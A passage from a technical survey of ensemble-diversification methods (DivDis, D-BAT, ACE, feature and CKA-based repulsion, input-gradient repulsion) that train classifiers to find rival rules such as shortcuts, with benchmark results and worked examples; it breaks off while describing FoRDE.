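Lee and colleagues used the Waterbirds benchmark, which consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographic backgrounds. Their labelled pictures showed only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a network could get every label right from the background alone. The unlabelled pictures came from the benchmark's validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so half of them show a bird on the opposite background. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. A classifier that used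 only the background would score close to 0%.

A plain ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using some labels to pick the better of its two members raised this only to 36.0%, so neither member had learned to classify reliably by the bird. Two heads trained by DivDis, with the same kind of selection, reached 82.4%. This is strong evidence that repulsion on unlabelled inputs can find a rule that independent training misses, but it doesn't show what the head that Lee and colleagues didn't select had learned.

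Another test of DivDis gives some evidence about what both heads learned. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photo, and in the labelled data a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. In the unlabelled data, the digits and photos were uncorrelated. Ordinary training and two methods designed to resist shortcuts did no better than chance at naming the vehicle, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. On a randomly chosen training image, heat maps of the regions that influenced each head showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the photo, though both predicted the same label.

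Lee and colleagues also ran a simpler test with three input features that each predicted the label, and measured how strongly each member's predictions correlated with each feature. The DivDis heads relied on different features, while independently trained networks all used roughly equal mixtures of the three. On a similar problem with two features, twenty linear heads together covered the whole range of linear boundaries that fit the labels.

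DivDis was less successful when the labelled data included a few mixed examples. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A method that gives extra weight to the examples an earlier network got wrong reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using labels for the shortcut, but 40.6% without those labels. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, DivDis reached 81.0% without shortcut labels, compared with 62.5% for the reweighting method.

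DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy at recognising tumours in images from a hospital that was missing from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best other method tested. The test used about 600,000 unlabelled images, so the method works at scale. But nobody deliberately added a shortcut to those images, so the result doesn't show whether the heads had learned competing rules.

### When the rules agree on most inputs

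Daniels and colleagues define the *mix rate* as the share of unlabelled inputs on which the rival rules disagree. They show that DivDis typically assumes a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT assumes 100%. The Waterbirds test suited DivDis because the rival rules disagreed on half of the unlabelled pictures.

For the colour and shape example, the table shows the loss that each method would assign to a population consisting of the two correct rules, if each member gives probability 0.99 to its preferred label and the two kinds of mixed input are equally common. A good method should give this population its lowest loss.

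| Mix rate | DivDis (mutual information) | D-BAT | ACE, assuming at least 10% | ACE, assuming at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At a mix rate of 10%, D-BAT penalises the correct rules heavily because they agree on the other 90% of the inputs, the ordinary red circles and blue squares that both rules label correctly. One member can reduce the loss on each of these inputs from 3.92 to 0.69 by becoming unsure and giving 0.5 instead of 0.99, and can reduce it further by giving the wrong label. In the four-input example, the labelled data would counteract this, since an unlabelled red circle is identical to a labelled one. But no two photos are identical, so a flexible network may be able to fit the labelled photos correctly while reversing its answers on similar unlabelled ones. The resulting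 disagreement doesn't come from any rule a person would recognise.

DivDis fails in a different way at high mix rates. If every unlabelled input is a red square or a blue circle, the colour and shape rules always give opposite answers. Mutual information can't distinguish the shape rule from a reversed colour rule on these inputs, so it penalises the correct pair as heavily as two copies of one rule.

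Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, demands disagreement only on some of the inputs. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. For two members and a bound of 10%, each update on a batch of 100 unlabelled inputs goes as follows:

1. For every input, ACE multiplies the members' probabilities to get the chance that the first answers no and the second yes, and the chance of the reverse.
2. It selects the five inputs with the highest chance of a no and a yes, and the five with the highest chance of a yes and a no.
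3. It treats those answers as if they were labels and trains each member towards its own. The other inputs in the batch exert no force.

The members start with small accidental differences, and ACE amplifies these where they are largest. In practice the bound starts at zero and rises gradually, so the first selections involve very few inputs. When one kind of mixed input is much rarer, a variant of the method selects the ten strongest disagreements of either kind.

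Training towards definite answers also discourages boundaries that pass through a cluster of similar inputs. Daniels and colleagues say that DivDis does not discourage such boundaries and is therefore more likely to find blends of two rules than the rules themselves. Their argument depends on the categories people use being separated by regions with few inputs, which is plausible for birds and backgrounds but far from certain in general.

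They compared the methods on six image and language datasets with complete shortcuts, at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with three random seeds per configuration. To score a population, they matched one member to the intended rule and the other to the shortcut, then scored each on its own rule. A population does well only if it contains both rules, so this measure tests for rival rules more directly than worst-group accuracy does.

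DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, and ACE with a bound of 50% beat them at mix rates of 50% and above. ACE still did worse when the bound was wrong. The 50% version performed poorly at lower mix rates, as the 7.39 in the table would suggest, and the 10% version became less accurate as the mix rate rose. Judging by the table, this may be because the 10% version gives the correct rules a loss of 0.04 at every mix rate, but at a mix rate of 50%, members that disagree on only a fifth of the mixed inputs can get the same loss.

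ACE's developers produced these results, and some of them work at AlignedAI, which has a patent pending on the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also tested ACE on detecting measurement tampering, where a model has to tell whether a good outcome really occurred or something interfered with the measurements. ACE was competitive on this task without access to the untrusted measurements. The task is closer to the problem of unintended goals than classifying pictures of birds is, because both hypotheses fit the trusted examples and only one of them concerns what people care about.

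### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues are more sceptical of the whole family of methods. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2024), they found that performance depends strongly on the unlabelled data and on the learning algorithm, including the network's architecture and pretraining. In standard tests on Waterbirds and Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects), replacing the best learning algorithm with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best network for one unlabelled set may not be the best for another, and training more members didn't solve the problem.

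The twenty linear heads covered every boundary consistent with the labels, which seems to conflict with the finding about more members, but that problem had two input features and all the heads could use both. In a pretrained image network, some features are much easier to use than others. If the network represents the background clearly and the bird's shape poorly, extra heads may produce more background classifiers that differ only slightly.

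ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, and Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the rate from the loss on held-out data, without labels for the mixed inputs. This weakens the objection that the methods work only at one mix rate. The methods still depend on unlabelled data, since ACE can't separate rules that agree on every input it receives.

They can also argue that the dependence is partly deliberate. Most of the ways two networks can differ don't matter, and Lee and colleagues use the unlabelled set to specify which ones do. A hospital that plans to use a classifier can collect unlabelled scans from its own machines, and it wants to know about disagreement on those scans. The argument is much weaker if the important inputs don't exist yet. An agent's designers can't collect examples of a situation that will first arise after deployment, and they may not think of simulating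 it.

Researchers disagree about how to tune these methods. Lee and colleagues tried a grid of settings on Waterbirds and found that accuracy on held-out labelled data rose and fell with worst-group accuracy, so they recommend tuning on labelled data alone. Daniels and colleagues reply that neither DivDis nor D-BAT offers a principled way to choose settings, because the methods' losses favour the correct rules only at particular mix rates. Lee and colleagues' recommendation is hard to extend to complete shortcuts, because the intended rule and the shortcut then both score perfectly on the labelled data.

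The objection about pretraining has no equally good answer. Repulsion can push a network towards another feature only if the network can compute that feature. Ordinary training has the same limitation, but people who use a population to look for rival rules have more reason to worry about it. If two heads still agree after training with repulsion, the labels and unlabelled inputs may leave only one possible rule, or the network may have been unable to express the alternative.

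*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of disagreement training that does not need a separate unlabelled set. This is convenient when no OOD data are available, but if the training data never contain a red square, the members' disagreement about red squares again depends on how the network generalises.

### Choosing a member, and what it costs

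Even when a population contains both the colour rule and the shape rule, someone still has to choose between them. The most direct way is to collect a few extra labels.

Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ and ask for labels for the top-ranked ones. They then keep the head that gets the most of these labels right. Their experiments used 16 labels by default. On planted shortcuts, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two other ways of using extra labels did with 128. One label was enough for the digits joined to photos.

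Choosing between the heads takes more labels when the inputs are picked at random, because inputs on which the heads agree don't help. At a mix rate of 50%, 5 random labels give at least a 95% chance of including a mixed input. The same chance takes 29 labels at a mix rate of 10% and 299 at 1%. But people can collect random labels before training begins.

A single labelled mixed input is enough to identify the better head only if the heads follow their rules perfectly. Suppose the better of two heads is right on 70% of the inputs where they disagree. Using one label from these inputs, we would pick the better head 70% of the time. With a majority vote over 15 labels, we would pick it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove a more general bound on the number of labels needed, which depends only on the number of heads and the gap in accuracy between the best head and the runner-up.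 Network size doesn't matter because the labels are used only to choose among heads that are already trained.

A single network's uncertainty would be a poor guide to which inputs need labels. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) considers a classifier that has learned a shortcut and selects the inputs it is least certain about for labelling. The shortcut makes it confident about many of the inputs it gets wrong, so it never selects them. Instead it selects uncertain inputs that it already classifies correctly, and learns little from their labels. Disagreement between ensemble members avoids this problem because it can pick out inputs even when every member is confident about them.

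Uncertainty estimates from models trained without repulsion can still be adequate when the data contain no misleading shortcut. Steger and colleagues started a digit classifier with 20 labelled images and repeatedly requested labels for the five unlabelled images it was most uncertain about. By the end, plain heads, repulsive heads and a plain ensemble of full networks all reached about the same accuracy.

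A person can also choose a head without any new labels by inspecting what it responds to. In the test with digits and photos, Lee and colleagues could pick the right head from one heat map of one training image, because they knew that the photo was the intended feature. This works best when the rival features occupy different parts of the picture. For an image of a red circle, a heat map would highlight the same pixels for a colour classifier and a shape classifier, so the person choosing would still need the label of a red square.

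## Repulsion between internal representations

Two classifiers can give a picture the same label while relying on different parts of it, as Lee and colleagues' heads did when one used the digit and the other the photo. The distance between their outputs on that picture is zero, but their *representations*, the activations of a chosen hidden layer on given inputs, may still differ. Some researchers therefore push the members' representations apart, hoping that every member can still label the training data correctly while using different features.

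### One classifier for all members

The best-known version of this idea comes from Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*. They start from a theory that many images contain several features, each enough on its own to give the right label. For example, a network can recognise a male lion by its mane or by its face. If all the networks in an ensemble rely on the mane, they may all fail on a lioness.

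The method splits each network into a feature extractor, which computes the activations of the last hidden layer, and a linear classifier, which turns those activations into class scores. Each ensemble member has its own extractor, but all members share one classifier, which is trained to improve their average fit to the labels.

Comparing features unit by unit makes sense because the members share a classifier. Without it, feature 17 might respond to fur in one member and to wheels in another, and two members could have the same features in a different order. The shared classifier gives feature 17 the same effect on the class scores in every member, so a member can't reorder its features without harming its predictions. Members can still reorder units in earlier layers, but this doesn't change the features that the kernel compares.

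The rest of the method is the Wasserstein update described earlier, applied to the features of a batch of training images. The Jacobian converts each step in the features into a change in the extractor's weights. This adds little computation: with ten members, one pass through the CIFAR-100 images took about 17 seconds, compared with 16 for a plain ensemble.

### Why the repulsion is projected

For a batch of a hundred images with a thousand features each, every member's representation is a list of 100,000 numbers, and kernels work badly in so many dimensions. Many of the differences between members' representations would also be useless. For example, if the classifier gives two features identical weights, a member can raise one and lower the other by the same amount without changing any class score.

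Yashima and colleagues therefore apply the repulsion only along directions that strongly affect the fit. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-likelihood of the labels with respect to member i's features on the batch. They form the matrix

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and keep its leading eigenvectors, at most as many as there are members. The kernel compares members only by their coordinates along these directions. Yashima and colleagues leave the fit gradient unprojected because they found that training was then more stable.

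They describe the method as one that doesn't directly diversify the logits. With a linear classifier, though, the projected distance depends on nothing but the logits. Write V for the classifier's weight matrix, y for the label as a list with a single 1, and p for the predicted probabilities. On one image, the gradient with respect to the features is

g = Vᵀ(y − p)

Each direction the projection keeps is a weighted sum of such gradients, so a member's coordinate along it is a weighted sum of terms of the form (y − p) · Vh, where h is the member's features. Vh is the logits apart from a constant bias. Two members with the same logits on every image in the batch therefore have the same coordinates, and no force acts between them.

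The method weights images differently from ordinary output repulsion. For the correct class, the factor y − p is about 0.01 when members assign it a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 when they assign it 0.5. Images that every member already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore contribute almost nothing, and the repulsion comes mostly from images that members still misclassify or classify with low confidence. This probably explains much of why the method doesn't underfit as output repulsion does.

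The projection also affects rival rules. Suppose the extractor in the colour and shape example computes two features, h₁ and h₂, and the shared classifier adds them. Member A computes (x₁, 0), which gives the colour rule, and member B computes (0, x₂), which gives the shape rule. Member C computes (0, x₁), which also gives the colour rule, but through h₂.

| Pair | Rules | Feature distance on a red circle | Distance after projection |
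|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Different | 1.41 | 0 |
| A and C | Same | 1.41 | 0 |
| B and C | Different | 0 | 0 |

Before the projection, the distance depends on which feature carries the signal, not on whether the signal comes from colour or shape. The projection correctly removes the redundant diversity between A and C, but it also removes the difference between A and B, which doesn't affect the fit on the training data either. Unlabelled red squares would separate the rules, but the projection in its current form can't use them because it needs labels to compute the likelihood.

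As with repulsion between outputs, the problem may be less severe in real networks.

### Four populations on the same photos

Yashima and colleagues trained ten-member populations of a wide residual network on two photo collections, with five random seeds each. They also tested the populations on copies of the test photos with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

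| Population | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.4 | 46.7 | 95.4 | 73.7 |
| Plain ensemble | 82.3 | 52.9 | 96.4 | 76.7 |
| Weight repulsion | 82.3 | 52.8 | 96.4 | 76.7 |
| Output repulsion | 79.0 | 49.5 | 96.1 | 75.7 |
| Feature repulsion | 82.9 | 53.5 | 96.5 | 77.3 |

Weight repulsion had almost no effect. Output repulsion lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, about two-thirds of what a plain ensemble gains over one network. Feature repulsion gained 0.6 points on both ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-100 photos. On the larger ImageNet dataset, in a single run with five members, feature repulsion matched the plain ensemble's 78.0% on ordinary photos and raised accuracy on corrupted ones from 40.9% to 42.4%.

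These gains are consistent but small, and the repulsion may not be responsible for all of them, because the method also puts a prior on the features. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 82.9% with a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, 82.7% with a normal prior, and 82.1% with a uniform prior, which amounts to no prior at all. The last figure is slightly below the plain ensemble's. A population with the shared classifier and the Cauchy prior but no repulsion would show how much the repulsion adds, but the comparison doesn't include one.

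Yashima and colleagues found more direct evidence of diversity in heat maps of the image regions that influenced each member. They compared the maps rather than the features because the members of a plain ensemble don't share a feature space. They measured overlap as the normalised dot product of two members' maps for the same test image, averaged over pairs and images. The maps overlapped less with feature repulsion than in the plain ensemble on every dataset, and the difference was larger on ImageNet, where a photo often contains several objects. On a photo of a lion, different members responded to the mane and the face.

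So the members did use different parts of an image, but this doesn't show whether they would have disagreed about a lioness. Yashima and colleagues suggest that their method collects both misleading and genuine features without needing inputs from the test distribution, but their evidence is accuracy on corrupted images. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they didn't plant a shortcut and check whether one member had avoided it.

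Feature repulsion also needs wide networks. It improved accuracy by only 0.2 points in the narrowest version of the network, from 80.1% to 80.3%, but by 0.6 points at twice that width and 0.5 at four times. On a residual network with only 64 final features for 100 classes, four members with repulsion reached 77.6%, compared with 77.4% for a plain ensemble. A narrow network presumably needs nearly all its features to tell the classes apart, so members can't differ much in which features they use. As the number of members grew towards 20, the plain ensemble's accuracy levelled off, while the repulsive population kept improving.

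### Comparing features without a shared classifier

Another way around the order of the units is to compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the measure that Gillis and colleagues later applied to their heads' activations. Collect a member's features in a table F with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each hidden unit, and subtract each column's average. Then compute

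K = FFᵀ

This N-by-N table contains the dot product of the features of every pair of inputs, so it records which inputs the layer treats as alike. It contains no hidden units, so their order can't matter. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two members' tables:

CKA(i, j) = Σ KᵢKⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢ² · Σ Kⱼ²)

where the sums run over the tables' entries. With this linear form, it lies between 0 and 1.

CKA does not change under rotations or uniform scaling, as *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) notes. This follows from the formula, since FR(FR)ᵀ = FRRᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ for a rotation R, and a uniform scale cancels in the ratio. Stretching along one direction changes CKA, even though the next layer can undo it as easily as a rotation or uniform scaling.

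The table gives CKA for some simple features, evaluated on one red circle, one blue square, one red square and one blue circle.

| One member's features | The other's features | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | (x₂, x₁) | 1 |
| (x₁, x₂) | (−3x₁, −3x₂) | 1 |
| (x₁, x₂) | (10x₁, x₂) | 0.71 |
| (x₁, x₂) | x₁ only | 0.71 |
| x₁ only | x₂ only | 0 |

Stretching the colour feature tenfold lowers CKA about as much as deleting the shape feature. A classifier can compensate for the stretch by dividing one weight by ten, but it can't recover a deleted feature. If the evaluation inputs contain only red circles and blue squares, every pair in the table has a CKA of 1, so this distance also requires mixed inputs.

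### Spreading members by energy

*Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (Smerkous, Bai and Li, 2024) uses CKA to push members apart. Simply adding the average CKA between members to the training loss would produce little repulsion between similar members. CKA is cos φ, where φ is the angle between two members' tables, and its slope, −sin φ, is close to zero when φ is small. The usual kernel also repels similar members only weakly.

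Their solution treats the members as charged particles on a sphere. Each pair adds an energy of

φ⁻ˢ

to the loss, where s is a positive number. With s = 2, the slope is 2/φ³ in size. At a CKA of 0.995, where φ is about 0.1, that is 2,000, while the slope of CKA itself is only 0.1. Smerkous and colleagues add small constants to the formula to keep the force from exploding when two members coincide.

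The loss sums this energy over several layers, mostly with larger weights for later ones. Early layers of different networks tend to learn similar simple features that all of them need, and strong repulsion there could remove those features. Too much weight on the last layer, however, harms accuracy. Smerkous and colleagues tuned these weights by hand or by search, and they list the number of settings as a limitation of the method. With five members, a training step took about twice as long as for a plain ensemble.

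They also applied the repulsion to synthetic outliers: grids, lines, artificial noise textures and heavily distorted training images. Members can have very different features on these inputs without reducing accuracy. A second term rewarded higher entropy in each member's predictions on the outliers, to make those predictions less confident.

The detection scores below use the entropy of the average prediction. All populations have five members.

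| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Plain ensemble | Energy term | Energy term and outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ambiguous digits | Clothing | 0.861 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.994 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.898 | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.669 | 0.721 | 0.816 |
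| TinyImageNet | Textures | 0.690 | 0.707 | 0.909 |

The energy term alone improved every score, by 0.005 to 0.086. Adding synthetic outliers improved detection much more in most rows, but Smerkous and colleagues added them together with the entropy term and didn't test that term alone. Training members to be unsure about strange images would raise these scores even if all the members were identical. The last column is therefore poor evidence that the members are diverse, though it is good evidence that the method produces a useful outlier detector.

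On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 96.2% with either version of the method. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 81.8% to 80.7% with the energy term alone and to 80.6% with the outliers added.

In a comparison on CIFAR-10 that followed D'Angelo and Fortuin's setup, SVGD with the energy kernel scored 0.892 at detecting images of house numbers by entropy, compared with 0.843 for the plain ensemble. It didn't improve detection by disagreement, scoring 0.710 against the ensemble's 0.736, although the two scores may be based on different measures of disagreement.

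### Same features, different rules

Neither method's results show whether members follow different rules, and there is reason to doubt that comparing representations can show this. A network's decision depends on both its features and how the last layer weights them. Suppose two members both compute the features (x₁, x₂), but one has the readout (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The first follows the colour rule and the second the shape rule. Their representations are identical on every input, so any distance between them is zero, however many red squares the evaluation inputs include.

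Opposite goals can also share a representation. If a reward function scores outcomes by w · h(x), then −w · h(x) uses the same features but reverses the ranking of every pair of outcomes. For example, an agent that seeks red objects and one that avoids them both need to represent red.

This also happens in trained networks. In DivDis, the head that relied on the digit and the head that relied on the photo sat on top of one shared network, so both received the same representation. The independence loss on their outputs separated the heads, which repulsion in that shared layer could not have done.

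The shared classifier of Yashima and colleagues prevents this particular failure, because members with the same readout give identical outputs whenever their features are identical. That guarantee is lost if similarity is measured with CKA. CKA doesn't change when the features are rotated, but the outputs stay the same only if the readout rotates with them. With the shared readout (1, 0), for example, the features (x₁, x₂) give the colour rule and (x₂, x₁) give the shape rule, yet their CKA is 1. Features h and −h also have a CKA of 1 but would give opposite preferences.

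The opposite failure, in which representations differ but behaviour doesn't, is probably more common. A ResNet-18 has 512 final features, and with ten classes only nine differences between scores affect the probabilities, so at least 503 independent directions in the final layer have no effect on predictions. Yashima and colleagues' projection removes these directions, but CKA includes them.

In Smerkous and colleagues' experiments, a large change in an ensemble's representations produced very little change in its measured behaviour. The CKA between members of a plain ensemble of five ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over layers, was 0.955. The energy term reduced it to 0.479, but the corresponding ensemble's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points and its detection of house numbers by 0.005. The members may have disagreed on inputs that the study didn't test.

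### Do similar representations predict similar behaviour?

Researchers have tested distances between representations most directly on networks trained without repulsion. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) argues that a good distance should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to other changes.

Ding and colleagues began by removing directions from the last-layer features of BERT, a language model, starting with those in which the features varied least. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining features to judge whether film reviews were positive. The CKA distance from the original features exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds only after 97% of the directions had been removed. By then, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to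 63%, with 50% being chance. They explain that the directions of greatest variation dominate CKA. A rule that depends on a weakly varying feature could therefore change without much effect on the CKA distance.

The *Procrustes distance* did better. It rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the damage after about 85% of the directions were gone, when accuracy was 70%. A third measure, PWCCA, looks for the most strongly correlated directions in two sets of features. It detected the damage after about 55% were gone, when accuracy was 75%, but it also gave very high dissimilarity for networks that differed only in their random seeds.

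Ding and colleagues then asked whether distances measured on familiar inputs predict how networks handle unfamiliar ones. In each group of about 100 networks, they compared every other network with the one that was most accurate on the unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the rank correlation between a network's distance from the most accurate one and the gap in accuracy between them, where 1 would be perfect.

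| Unfamiliar inputs | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted photos | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The first row comes closest to testing rival rules. All 100 networks started from the same pretrained BERT and were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They performed about equally well on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on pairs where the second sentence reuses the first one's words without following from it. Some networks had evidently come to rely on word overlap more than others, and this difference was partly detectable in their representations of ordinary sentences. This is encouraging because it required no mixed inputs.

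The result didn't carry over to the other rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in those groups, and that differences in pretraining may have obscured the signal. The test also compares overall accuracy rather than individual answers, so it can't distinguish two networks that are each right about half the time but wrong on entirely different sentences.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) also compared individual answers. Their benchmark tests 24 similarity measures on networks that classify text, images or the nodes of graphs. For networks that differed only in their seeds, they correlated each measure with the difference between the networks' predicted probabilities. In the examples they report in detail, the correlation for CKA was 0.58 for a graph network, 0.48 for BERT and 0.30 for a ResNet-18. No measure exceeded 0.45 for the ResNet-18. For BERT, the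 correlation for PWCCA was −0.32, so models that were more similar by this measure tended to disagree more.

In another test, they added an artificial feature, or shortcut, to the training inputs. The shortcut always revealed the label, revealed it only part of the time, or was random. They trained five networks in each condition and computed the networks' representations of test inputs with random shortcuts. Under a good measure, two networks from the same condition should be more alike than two from different conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for the graph network and the ResNet-18 but only 0.38 for BERT. The best measures for BERT, based on which inputs lie nearest one another, reached 0.64.

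Representations can thus reveal which features a network relies on, sometimes perfectly. But the test inputs here included mixed inputs, and networks that follow different rules give different answers on these, so one could compare the outputs directly. Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that did well across all tests and kinds of data, and warn that two networks with the same behaviour can still differ internally.

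Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, approached the question from the other side and asked what equal predictions imply about representations. They studied networks that score each label y by the dot product of the input's features f(x) and a vector g(y) for the label, which covers most classifiers and language models. If two such networks give the same probabilities on every input, their features must be the same up to an invertible linear map:

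f(x) = A f′(x)

This requires the features and the label vectors to span the whole feature space, which can happen only if there are more labels than features. A language model with about 50,000 tokens and a few thousand features easily meets this condition. The ResNet-18 with ten classes doesn't, so identical predictions still leave most of its features undetermined. Even where the theorem holds, A may stretch some directions more than others, so CKA can be well below 1 for two networks with identical predictions.

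When two networks' predictions are only nearly equal, their features may not be linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this can happen however small the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions is. In a version of their construction with four classes and two features, one network places cats, dogs, cars and trucks in that order around a circle, each at the position of its label vector. The other uses the order cats, cars, dogs, trucks. As the label vectors grow longer, both networks give the correct class a probability close to 1, so their predictions converge. But cats and cars are opposite each other in the first network and neighbours in the second, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

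If the four classes are equally common, the CKA between these two networks is 0.5. An energy term could therefore roughly halve the similarity between members by arranging the classes in different orders, without changing the label of any familiar image. The order might still matter for ambiguous images, because it affects which classes compete.

Nielsen and colleagues found that networks with similarly good performance on CIFAR-10 can have very dissimilar representations, apparently for this kind of reason. They also define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary. Networks that are close by this measure are guaranteed to have similar representations. The measure is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, which barely affect the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

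In their synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* likewise found that CKA between image networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Wide networks therefore give feature repulsion the most room to work, as Yashima and colleagues found, but without it they tend towards the same representation.

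## Repulsion between input gradients

Two members can share a representation and still follow different rules, because their last layers can weight it differently. Their *input gradients* would then differ. The input gradient ∇f is the derivative of a network's output with respect to each part of its input, so it depends on every layer, including the last. Reordering or rescaling hidden units doesn't change the gradient.

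In the colour and shape example, the colour rule f = x₁ has the gradient (1, 0) and the shape rule f = x₂ has the gradient (0, 1). Both output 1 on a red circle, but each rule's output changes only with its own feature. A distance between gradients therefore separates the two rules on the training inputs, without needing a red square, where their outputs differ.

### Gradients at right angles

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, introduced *local independence training*. For each pair of members f and g, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

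λ · cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x))

averaged over the training inputs x, where λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

Suppose we add a little random noise δ to an input, equally strong in every direction. The output of f changes by about δ · ∇f and the output of g by about δ · ∇g. The correlation between these two changes is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and their mutual information is

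I = −½ ln(1 − cos²)

The penalty is zero only when the input gradients are at right angles. Local independence training makes predictions independent across slight variations of each training input, whereas DivDis does so across a set of unlabelled inputs. Both methods treat a classifier and its reverse as the same rule, since a cosine of −1 gives the same penalty as a cosine of 1.

In the colour and shape example, the penalty guarantees that two members disagree about red squares. For members with weights w and v, the dot product of the gradients is

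w · v = ½ [ (w₁ + w₂)(v₁ + v₂) + (w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂) ]

Fitting the labels makes both sums equal 1. If the gradients are also at right angles, the product of the two differences is −1. These differences are the members' outputs on a red square, so one output is positive and the other negative. The penalty is also zero for other pairs, such as (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔), but in every such pair one member makes the same decisions as the colour rule and the other makes the same decisions as the shape rule.

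Ross and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known rival rules. In one test, four rules each used a different pair of the eight input features, and all four gave the same labels on the training data. Logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine fitted those data almost perfectly. On test sets where only one of the rules determined the label, these models' accuracy was between 47% and 77%, because they had learned mixtures of the rules. A population of four networks trained with the penalty closely recovered the four rules.

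In a follow-up study on real data, *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained ensembles on the half of each dataset closest to the average and tested them on the outer half. They scored each ensemble by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Repulsion between input gradients raised the score from 0.87 for a plain ensemble to 0.96 on the Ionosphere radar data, and from 0.92 to 0.96 on a mushroom dataset. On three other datasets, the gain was 0.01 or less.

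They also predicted deaths in intensive care. With 1,000 training examples, the penalty raised the score from 0.684 to 0.711, but with more than a million it made no difference. One would expect this if fewer rules fit the larger dataset.

The intensive care networks also differed in a way that doctors could interpret. High creatinine and high blood urea nitrogen are both signs of kidney failure. Ordinary networks associated high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused the clinicians Ross and colleagues consulted. Networks trained with the penalty relied on different signs from one another, and one correctly associated high creatinine with a higher risk.

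Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, ran a test closer to the planted-shortcut experiments. Each of their pictures combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photo, and any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks, repeating this five times, and every network used only the digit and did no better than chance when the label depended on another part of the picture. When they penalised networks for aligned input gradients, the networks as a group also learned patterns that ordinary training had ignored.

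They explain why differences in slope should lead to different predictions elsewhere. Near a training input x₀, a member's output is approximately

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇f(x₀)

Every member fits the labels, so the first term is about the same for all of them. The penalty makes the second term differ between members, so their predictions diverge as x moves away from x₀. The formula is exact at any distance for linear rules, but in a deep network it may become inaccurate long before x resembles a red square.

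Teney and colleagues penalise the plain dot product rather than the squared cosine. In the linear example, this penalty has no minimum. The colour and shape rules have a dot product of 0. The weights (3, −2) and (−2, 3) make the same decisions as those rules, but their dot product is −12, and larger weights would lower it further without changing any decision.

### A kernel for gradients

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, built a kernel from input gradients and used it in D'Angelo and Fortuin's update. They call the method FoRDE, for "first-order repulsive deep ensemble". Each training step on a batch of images goes as follows:

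1. For every image and every member, FoRDE computes the gradient of the true label's log-probability with respect to the pixels.
2. It divides each gradient by its length, which gives a unit vector s.
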